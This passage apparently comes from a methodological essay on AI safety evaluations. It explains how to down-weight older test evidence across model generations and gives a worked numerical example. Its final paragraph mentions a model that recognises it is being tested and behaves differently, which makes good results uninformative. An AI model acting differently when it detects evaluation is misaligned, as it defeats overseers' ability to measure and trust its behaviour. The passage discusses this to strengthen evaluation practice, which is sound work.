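Evaluators would waste a lot of evidence if they responded to the warning in the strictest way, by discarding all old evidence whenever a new model appears. Misbehaviour rates often change little between neighbouring models, and a correction can be useful even after the bias it corrects has shifted. Even Barnett and Thiergart recommend running evaluations when the assumptions behind them are unproven. They object only to using the results to argue that a system is safe.

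Evaluators can give old evidence less weight as it ages. Suppose a test understated the last model's ability by 15 points, and this error typically shifts by about 5 points per generation. A small new sample suggests an understatement of only 5 points for the new model, with a standard error of 5. The two sources are equally uncertain, so the best estimate is their average, 10 points. If the old measurement were two generations old and the shifts were independent, it would get only a third of the weight, and the estimate would be 8.3 points. Evaluators can estimate the typical shift from validation by generation, which is another reason to keep that record.

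This weighting works for gradual change. It would fail if a new model began to recognise the test, because past shifts give no information about how large that sudden change would be. Evaluators who suspect this has happened should rely only on the new measurements, and treat a good result as uninformative if the model could have recognised those as a test too.
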